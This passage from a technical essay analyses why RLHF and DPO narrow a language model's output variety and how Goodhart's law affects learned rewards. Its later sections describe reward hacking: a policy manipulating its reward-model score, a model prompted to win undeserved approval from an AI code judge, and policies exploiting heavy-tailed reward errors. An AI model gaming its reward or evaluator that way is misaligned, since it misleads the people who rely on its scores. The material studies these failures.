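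With the penalty, a fixed score can even make any chosen distribution the only optimum, as long as that distribution gives some probability to exactly the outputs that the reference model can produce. The developer takes the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π_target(y)/π_ref(y))

where π_target is the distribution the developer wants. This is the rearrangement on which DPO depends.

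Suppose raters like the lighthouse story and the fox story equally. The reference model writes the lighthouse story 90 percent of the time and the fox story 10 percent, and the developer wants an even split. With β = 1, the lighthouse story needs a reward of log(0.5/0.9), about −0.59, and the fox story needs log(0.5/0.1), about 1.61. A reward model would learn this 2.2-point gap only if raters chose the fox story nine times out of ten. If their choices instead reflect their equal liking, both stories get the same score and the model keeps its 90–10 split.

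To produce the even split, the raters would have to misreport their taste by an exact amount that depends on facts they never see. With β = 0.1, they would have to choose the fox story 55 percent of the time instead of 90. If the developer switched to a reference model that told the fox story 90 percent of the time, the raters would have to favour the lighthouse story instead, although neither story had changed. The reward that yields the even split therefore encodes the desired distribution rather than anyone's opinion of a story.

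Korbak and colleagues recommend first defining the distribution the model should have, then training the model to approximate it as a separate step. RLHF defines this distribution by turning ratings into exponential weights, but a developer could instead remove unacceptable outputs and leave the others in their original proportions. This method needs only a pass-or-fail judgement of each output, and it preserves whatever variety the acceptable outputs had. But it can't correct the 90–10 split, because both stories pass.

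In ordinary RLHF, then, the model's incentive to vary its outputs comes from the penalty, not from the raters. The penalty's strength, β, is normally the same whether a user asks for a bedtime story or the capital of France.

### What a rater would have to see

To judge whether a model repeats itself, a person needs at least two of its answers to the same prompt. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) established a related fact about statistical forecasts. If a forecaster reports a number about a distribution and is graded by the squared difference between that number and one random draw, the forecaster does best by reporting the mean. No grading rule based on one draw makes the true variance the best report, and the same holds for the repeat chance, the probability that two draws match. To convey the repeat chance under such a rule, the forecaster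 would have to report practically the entire distribution, with a probability for every possible output.

A grader can score a forecaster's report of the repeat chance using two draws. The outcome is 1 if the draws match and 0 if they differ, and the penalty is the squared difference between the outcome and the report. The report with the lowest average penalty is the true repeat chance. One draw is not enough, because any single number that one draw can grade must keep its value when two distributions that share it are mixed. The repeat chance does not, since it is 1 for always telling the lighthouse story and 1 for always telling the fox story, but 0.5 for an even mixture of the two policies. This theorem is about grading rules, so it applies to raters only by analogy, but people who see one answer at a time lack the same information.

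RLHF raters already compare two outputs at a time and may well notice when they are nearly identical, but the form lets them record only which output is better. A button marked "nearly the same" would let them record the similarity too. If raters pressed it for 300 of 1,000 pairs, each made of two independent answers from the same model, the model's repeat chance would be about 30 percent by the raters' own standard of similarity.

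The right number of outputs to score together depends on how many outputs each person will see at once. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that this number can change which policy is best when the objective isn't linear, but never when it is an expected score. If we square each distinct story's share of a batch of n stories from the even policy and add the squares, the total averages 0.5 + 0.5/n, which is 0.55 for ten stories and 0.75 for two. For a batch of one it is 1, the same as for a model that always tells the lighthouse story. Mutti and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a developer can lose by optimising for an infinite batch when the real one is finite. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so batch size matters most for someone who sees only a few answers.

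Showing more outputs doesn't help if the judgement is still about the best one. GX-Chen and colleagues note that when everyone shares one score, a model can maximise the expected score of the best of n outputs by giving the same top-scoring output n times. Differences in taste change this. Suppose half of all children want the lighthouse story and half want the fox story, and a child who gets the right one is worth one point. If each child hears one story, the average is 0.5 for every p. If each child hears two independently drawn stories and counts only the better one, the average is

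0.5 + p(1 − p)

which peaks at 0.75 when the model tells each story half the time. GX-Chen and colleagues proved this for any number of equally common tastes, each with its own single best output. As long as the score goes to sets of two or more, the even policy is the only optimum. Other researchers had already built training methods on sets of outputs. The disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model treats as error is here the reason to vary the answers.

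Judging originality requires still more information, because originality depends on what else has been written by the time someone reads the text. A parent who hears one story from a chatbot doesn't know whether the family next door got the same one, or whether a rival company's chatbot produces it too. A reward model receives only the prompt and the text, so at best it reflects the body of work that the raters knew when they made their choices.

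### A rater who knows the literature

An experienced editor can often recognise an original story from that story alone, because the editor compares it with thousands of others from memory. The editor can also mark down stock plots and phrases that a less well-read rater would enjoy. Scores based on such judgements can therefore steer a model away from clichés, and a developer who wants original writing has good reason to pay for expert ratings.

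Suppose the editor gives 9 to a story narrated by the tide and 8 to the lighthouse and fox stories. Without a KL penalty, the highest-scoring policy is to tell every child the tide story. The first family to use the trained model gets something original. By the thousandth family, every child in the class may know the story, but it still scores 9 because the editor judged it, correctly, before the model had told it to anyone.

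Raters' memories could partly correct this, since a contractor who has read the tide story ten times in a week may start to prefer other stories. But what a rater has read before is another kind of hidden context, so the fit combines the choices of fresh and weary raters into one score. That score stays the same however often the model tells the story.

If the developer collects new ratings after each release and trains again, the tide story's score can fall as the story spreads. This is a slow, informal version of the changing reward that Zahavy and colleagues describe, and it has the same weakness. The model may switch from the tide story to the raters' next favourite, so that all families hear the same new story each season.

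### Novelty scores and a fixed corpus

A program could instead compare each output with a large fixed collection of earlier writing and give a higher score to texts that resemble nothing in it. It has advantages over a human reader because it can search more books than anyone could remember, apply the same standard to every text and catch close copies of obscure works. It would help a developer who mainly wants to stop a model from reproducing old material.

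A novelty score that compares each output with a fixed corpus would not stop the model from repeating itself. Suppose the scores, from 0 to 1, are 0.2 each for the lighthouse and fox stories and 0.9 for the tide story. A model that always tells the tide story has an average novelty of 0.9, even after a million tellings. The company could check every answer and find each one highly original compared with the corpus. Because the corpus is fixed, the novelty score is a fixed score for single outputs, so the linearity argument applies in full.

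The obvious repair is to add the model's own stories to the corpus. The tide story's novelty then drops at the next update, and the score now depends on the policy. If the corpus is rarely updated, the model can still settle on one story between updates. A company can log its own model's stories but generally can't see those written by its rivals' models.

Passaro and colleagues describe a reward that needs no separate corpus. They represent each image as a list of numbers and lower its reward the closer that list is to the average for the model's current images. The reward for the same picture can therefore fall as the model produces it more often.

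A fixed collection can help to preserve variety if the comparison is between whole collections. One standard measure of the difference between two collections is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Write S(X, Y) for the average similarity between a random item from X and an independent random item from Y. Then

MMD² = S(model, model) + S(corpus, corpus) − 2·S(model, corpus)

S(model, corpus) compares each output separately with the fixed corpus and averages the scores. S(corpus, corpus) is constant. Only S(model, model) compares the model's outputs with one another, so if the model starts to repeat a story that is no closer to the corpus than its other stories, only this term rises.

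Passaro and colleagues use this measure to keep a model's images, as a collection, close to those it produced before training. Minimising it rewards similarity to the older collection, so it can preserve variety but does not reward originality. A developer who wanted both variety and originality would have to penalise images for resembling earlier work and for resembling each other, and decide how heavily to weigh each penalty against quality.

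## How optimisation turns a small preference into near-uniform output

In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that rewards varied answers, and developers usually keep its weight, β, small. The model can then give the same answer almost every time, even if only a slight majority of raters prefer it. The formula for the best policy shows how large this effect is for any majority and any β.

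### The arithmetic of a majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the case of two outputs. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B. An exact Bradley–Terry fit then scores A higher by ln(p/(1 − p)) points. The best policy multiplies A's odds by e raised to this lead divided by β. The exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves

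π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of writing A are the raters' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model would write A as often as raters prefer it. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, so the exponent is between 10 and 100.

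| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A at β = 1 | Model gives A at β = 0.1 | Model gives A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The column for β = 0.1 can be pictured as the result of polling random panels of ten raters until one is unanimous, then giving its answer. If 55 percent of raters prefer A, the first unanimous panel will choose A 88 percent of the time.

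The reference model's odds enter the formula only once, so a modest majority of raters can outweigh them. If the reference model writes B nine times as often as A but 60 percent of raters prefer A, the trained model gives A 86 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

The effect is similar with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55 percent, better access to education and training 20, a universal basic income 15, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10. If raters choose between any two of these answers in proportion to their survey shares, and the reference model is neutral, a model trained at β = 0.1 would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99 percent of the time. The other three answers, which 45 percent of people chose, would together appear about once in 23,000 requests.

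Someone who wants a single correct answer can also lose out. Another of their examples is a hard geometry problem for which 60 percent of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40 percent use coordinates. At β = 0.1, the model would try coordinates about once in 59 attempts. If only coordinates work, a user would need about 59 attempts on average to see them, instead of two or three.

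### How indifference becomes a habit

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to cases where raters have no strong preference, such as a choice between two synonyms. The raters split almost evenly, but the best policy, they write, would use one of the words nearly all the time. Whether this happens depends on β and on how even the split is. With an exact tie, the model uses the two words in the same proportions as the reference model. A 51–49 split becomes only 60–40 at β = 0.1, but 98–2 at β = 0.01. A scoring error of 0.04 points has the same effect as a 51–49 split, so noise can also make the model favour one synonym.

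The same thing can happen with characters and plots. Slocum's team used a model they had trained with DPO to generate 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often repeated the doctor's name and relationship to the patient. Both stories they print from this model are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. Raters probably didn't have strong feelings about the name.

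### When collapse is the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, applied the same reasoning to rewards of any kind, including automatic checks. For any two outputs, the best policy satisfies

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. In the researchers' example, two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which the researchers describe as commonly used, the higher-reward output becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

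If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and β has no effect. This is usual in mathematics and programming, where a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. A correct but unusual solution that starts out 15 times rarer than the standard one is still 15 times rarer at the optimum, however weak the penalty.

In the remaining case, one output has the higher reward and the other is more likely under the reference model. Only one value of β then makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1, in which the lower-scoring output is almost seven times as likely under the reference model. The two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. At β = 0.15 the lower-scoring output is still more likely, at β = 0.1 the higher-scoring one is, and at β = 0.01 the higher-scoring one is about ten billion times as likely. Since every pair of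 outputs has its own balance point, no single β can give all the good outputs a real chance of being produced, and changing β mostly changes which ones the model rarely produces.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can lose variety even when training works as its developers intended. Under the usual settings, the best policy often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, so the loss would occur even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation.

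They also ran an experiment in which training seems to have narrowed the output more than the formula predicts. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned one point if the model formatted it correctly, and anything else earned nothing. They tried several values of β and repeated the training several times. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the model had favoured before training. Equal rewards should have preserved the original odds, but the runs that settled on 2 even reversed them. The optimum alone can't explain these results, so the course of training must matter too.

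### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "preference collapse" to the extreme case, in which a model almost entirely disregards what a minority prefers. Xiao and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed reward models that were too simple or had too little data.

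Their standard is that a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. They mention a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and a model that always names the more popular dish can't show the split.

Ordinary RLHF can miss this standard because it magnifies majorities and passes on the reference model's bias. Suppose again that the reference model writes B nine times as often as A, and that 60 percent of raters prefer A. At β = 1, RLHF doesn't magnify the majority, but it keeps all of the reference model's bias, so the trained model writes A only 14 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes A 86 percent of the time. A β of about 0.156 would produce the right 60 percent, but only for this pair.

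Xiao and colleagues also measured the mismatch in real models, as the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution implied by the reward model, where 0 is a perfect match. After standard RLHF, the divergence was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Neither model matched the preferences it was trained on, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the mismatch came from exaggerating the majority's preferences and how much from the reference model's bias.

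Matching people's preferences is not always the right goal. If 80 percent of raters pick the correct date for a battle, users want that date every time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Where disagreement is random error, magnifying the majority removes mistakes, as a majority vote would. But because β is normally the same for every prompt, a 60–40 split becomes 98–2 whether the 40 percent misread the question or prefer a different kind of poem.

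### What causes the collapse?

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the form of the KL penalty, because it does two jobs with one setting:

β·KL(π, π_ref) = β·(cross-entropy) − β·(entropy)

The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the model's outputs. It is high when the model writes things the reference model rarely would. Lowering β lets the model move away from the reference model, but it also weakens the entropy term, which rewards variety. With a neutral reference model, the entropy would need a weight of 1 for the model to reproduce the raters' proportions, and the usual weight is 10 to 100 times smaller.

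Sinha and colleagues blame the expected reward itself. They studied an idealised model that has one adjustable number for each output and improves its expected reward in tiny steps. The odds between outputs i and j then change at the rate

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p_i is the model's current probability of giving output i, and a_i is the amount by which that output's reward exceeds the model's current average. The probabilities appear because the model learns from its own samples. An output that it produces often gets more updates, which makes it more common still.

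This can widen a gap between outputs that earn the same reward. Suppose a model answers a request for a story with a lighthouse story 30 percent of the time, a fox story 20 percent and nonsense the other 50 percent. Each story earns 1 point and nonsense earns 0. The lighthouse story starts at 60 percent of the stories. Solving the equation gives it a share of 83 percent when nonsense has fallen to 1 percent of answers, and 93 percent when nonsense has fallen to 0.1 percent.

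Training can even favour a common output over a better one at first. If the model gives an answer half the time and that answer's reward is 0.2 above average, the answer's update signal is 0.1. An answer that beats the average by 0.5 but appears only 1 percent of the time has a signal of 0.005, so it falls further behind the common one.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where an agent got the same reward for finishing in either of two places, one with 35 routes to it and the other with 7. They trained the agent with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt with others from the same batch, and added a bonus for entropy. By the end of training, the agent went to the place with 35 routes nearly every time. It had found both places early on, so the result wasn't caused by a failure to discover the second. Something similar may happen in text, where a model can word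 a familiar plot in many ways and each version contributes to the updates for that plot.

Their claim that collapse is inevitable applies only to expected reward without a penalty. They acknowledge that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure, but say that it needs careful tuning. In effect, the penalty subtracts β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each output's reward, so an output's reward falls as its probability rises relative to the reference model. In the story example, this would eventually bring the two stories back to 60–40. But if β is small, the penalty is weak, and training may end long before it has much effect. This is a plausible explanation for the runs in which Qwen gave only one number, although the experiment did not test it.

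Another explanation concerns the direction in which the penalty measures distance between the two models. The usual "reverse" KL averages over the trained model's outputs, whereas "forward" KL averages over the reference model's outputs and so heavily penalises the trained model for dropping any of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) both attribute lost variety to reverse KL's tendency to settle on one mode, or cluster of similar answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible model can match a varied target with either form of KL, so the main problem is that the target has little variety. The final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that under common settings both penalties tend to favour a single high-reward region.

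The direction still makes a difference to how much survives. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under a forward penalty:

π*(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here probability falls much more slowly as the reward drops. Take a neutral reference model, an 80–20 preference and β = 0.01. The less popular output appears about once in 280 answers under the forward penalty and about once in 10^60 under the reverse one. The comparison is rough, because the same β doesn't represent the same strength in both penalties. And if two outputs have equal rewards, both penalties leave the reference model's imbalance as it was. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same broad family does not remove the bias.

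*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims that the penalty prevents collapse, but whether it does depends on how much probability the less popular outputs keep. If raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and the reference model gives both equal probability, the best policy without a penalty never gives B. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, it gives B 1.7 percent of the time. At β = 0.01, B's probability is about one in 4 × 10^17, so a service that answered this request a billion times a day would give B about once in a million years. At β = 1, B's probability is 40 percent, the same as its share of the raters' preferences.

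All these positions are compatible with the same curve. The penalty preserves more variety than no penalty would, but at its usual strength it preserves very little. Slocum and colleagues are right that the standard form ties variety to closeness to the reference model, but the pressure to repeat one answer comes from the expected reward, not the penalty. The more substantial disagreement is over whether training follows the curve at all, and Sinha's equation gives a reason to expect that training sometimes overshoots it.

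### Raters' taste for familiar text

Small preferences do more damage when they point in the same direction, because random ones would sometimes favour rare outputs. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters generally prefer familiar, predictable text. They call this "typicality bias" and base the claim on several findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also give too much weight to examples that come easily to mind, and look less critically at information that fits what they already believe.

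To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then measured how predictable each answer was to two base models, meaning models with only pretraining, and modelled the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

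Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model, and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

The pairs had equal correctness ratings, but their quality may have differed in other ways. A clearly organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case raters are rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. The result shows that raters favour predictable text, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. The reason matters less for variety, because training responds to the score regardless of why raters gave it.

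The consequence follows from substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy. The factor exp(r(y)/β) now includes π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref(y) already in the formula:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so among equally useful answers, the trained model exaggerates the base model's preference for familiar ones. If the base model has a 60–40 split between two equally good stories, training without the bias would keep that split. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the split becomes 94–6. Raters would have to slightly favour the rarer story to make it more common, but typicality bias makes them favour the more common one.

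That figure is probably too high for long answers. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the log-likelihood per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to average predictability per token, the bonus in a 100-token answer is α/100 times its total log-probability, and γ becomes 1 + α/(100β). With α = 0.57, γ is about 1.06 at β = 0.1, which would turn the 60–40 split into 61–39, and about 1.57 at β = 0.01, which would turn it into 65–35. The split still widens, but by far less. The effect would be stronger for short outputs such as one-line jokes.

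Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a cause of lost variety that lies in the data and would remain even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. The formula supports this, but it also shows that a weak penalty amplifies the bias's effect. The extra sharpening is α/β, so the same preference for familiar text adds ten times as much sharpening at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

### How closely real models follow the formulas

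These results describe a policy that maximises the objective exactly, using scores that fit raters' choices exactly. Real training does neither.

If only one rater compares two outputs, the winner gets 100 percent of the votes, and fitting that vote exactly would require an infinite gap between the two scores. Reward models avoid this because one network scores every output, so it learns from similar comparisons and smooths over individual votes. Its gap for a pair may therefore be smaller than the raters' true split implies, which would leave more variety than the table predicts. The gap may also favour the output that fewer raters prefer. The reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested agreed only modestly with people, and training magnifies a mistaken gap just as much as a correct one.

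The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Readers can therefore infer little about variety from a published β unless the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

Developers also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI has used early stopping to limit bias. This should leave the model between the reference model and the optimum, with more variety than the formula predicts. But they note that training still moves the model towards a biased target, so stopping early can reduce the problem but not remove it. A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt and can't set the probability of each output independently, so what it learns from one request affects its answers to others.

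Some developers don't use the KL penalty at all. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, those who trained reasoning models often dropped it to help the models learn. As models began to use external tools on a large scale, developers went back to limiting how far a model moves during training, but they now tend to limit its drift from the version that generated the training samples, not from a fixed reference model. Without a KL penalty, the model's final mixture of top-scoring answers depends on the course of training, during which Sinha's feedback loop favours answers that were common at the start.

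Finished chatbots show gaps as large as the formulas predict. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts for which they should have chosen evenly among several options. More than 94 percent of the calls produced the same option. In some cases the favourite led by more than 14 in log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. An 80–20 preference at β = 0.1 would produce almost the same odds. The study traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. That training can include imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the similarity in size doesn't prove that magnified majority preferences are the cause.

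## Which forms of Goodhart's law apply to a learned reward

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, and most of them can affect a learned reward. Some make individual answers worse while their scores keep rising. The loss of variety is unusual because it can happen even when every score is right, so whether it counts as a case of Goodhart's law depends on how one interprets the law.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants by what causes the collapse.

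### Four variants

Regressional Goodhart needs only random error. Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus noise. The highest-scoring answer out of a thousand is probably good, but noise has probably raised its score too, so its quality will tend to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its scores. Discounting corrects the developer's expectations of quality, but if the noise is equally large for every answer, the ranking doesn't change and training still favours the same answer.

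Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between the reward and what people want no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons a reward model learned from, it may give longer answers higher scores at any length, and training will make the policy's answers longer even after extra words stop helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred a short one. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The learned rule may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to the start of a curve, or the relationship itself may change, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

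In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add words without adding information. Causal Goodhart also includes measures that were accurate until someone acted on them. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds many in one place, the windmills change the wind, and the model no longer applies.

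Similarly, an editor's originality score for the tide story goes out of date once a model has generated that story for many families.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may not be historical, British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. With a reward model, the agent would be a policy that actively manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

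Scores can look manipulated even without an adversary. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026), a language model prompted to win undeserved approval from an AI judge of computer code failed to raise the judge's scores. But choosing among honest attempts by the judge's scores was enough to produce gaps of 0.53 between those scores and the results of running the code.

### The proxy as goal plus error

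The formal version starts from the equation

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat optimisation as discarding every option except those with the highest M. The options can be anything that has a score, from research papers to the weights of a neural network. They then study G among the options with M above a cutoff m, and a higher cutoff represents harder optimisation.

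El-Mhamdi and Hoang classified the results by the correlation between M and G among the options that remain. They called Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi also tracked the average of G, which gave four cases.

| Case | Correlation between M and G as m rises | Average of G as m rises |
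|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The benign case arises when the goal and the error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. For large m, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that

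E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (Var(G) + C)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2C)

where C is the covariance between the goal and the error. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 0.5, and the two are unrelated, so C = 0. The fraction is then 1/1.5, so the goal gains two thirds of each unit of proxy and the rest is error.

Over all the options in this example, the correlation between measure and goal is 0.82. Among those with M above 5, about one option in 45,000, the correlation drops to 0.29. These options average 5.27 on the measure and 3.51 on the goal, compared with zero on both before selection. Selecting by the measure still brings a large gain, but the measure is then a poor guide to which of the remaining options is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the correlation goes to zero as the cutoff m grows, whatever the covariance.

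The covariance C between the goal and the error affects how much of a gain in M is also a gain in G. If the reward model tends to underrate good answers, with C = −0.3, G rises by 0.78 for each unit gained in M. If it tends to overrate them, with C = 0.3, G rises by 0.62. The condition on the variances also matters, because when the error varies more than the goal and has a strong enough negative covariance with it, selecting for M lowers G.

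Normal distributions have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a light one, an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several combinations of goal and error distributions. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the average goal rises at first and then levels off. A higher cutoff then selects only for larger errors, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top options becomes negative.

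They also estimated how selective a decision-maker can safely be. With a heavy-tailed error and an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the error is normal instead, their approximation implies that with a correlation of 0.99, the measure stays informative until selection reaches roughly one option in 50 billion.

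Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options. For a large cutoff m, the average goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With b = 3, doubling the cutoff cuts the average goal to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster here, the reverse of what one might expect, so the damage depends on which options have the largest errors as well as on how large those errors get.

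### When a KL penalty protects against error

Developers use the KL penalty partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when it can do this. They assume that usefulness has a light tail but no upper limit. If the error also has a light tail and is independent of usefulness, the best policy's usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If the error has a heavy tail, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high expected score while barely diverging from the reference model and being no more useful than it.

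This happens because a policy can reach extreme scores with little KL divergence if those scores are not very rare under the reference model. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x², so that scores above a million occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces such an answer once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has an expected score at least 10 points higher, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the chance of a score above x were e^(−x), the same change would require a divergence of about 10.

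If those extreme scores are errors, the new policy gives a worthless answer once in 100,000 times and is otherwise no better than before. It has changed so little that it keeps nearly all of the reference model's variety. A KL penalty can therefore fail completely to protect against wrong scores even when almost no variety is lost.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case real reward models resemble. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. One test was ambiguous, but the scores mostly looked normally distributed and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. If a model wrote the highest-scoring one they found in 1 percent of its answers, its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

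These results are reassuring but indirect. A light-tailed score is evidence of a light-tailed error, but not proof, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors and usefulness are probably not independent in practice. Their heavy-tailed result, in turn, shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as a pass-or-fail test, rules out this particular failure.

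### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation takes many judgements by the true standard, which are expensive to collect from people. In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

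They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gold score followed

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

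where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so their curves peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

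They also connected the curves to the four variants. Under their simple model of regressional Goodhart, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The actual gold score did fall, so they attributed the decline, and most of the b term, to extremal Goodhart.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices as the gold standard, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split one preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against the first model, and after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

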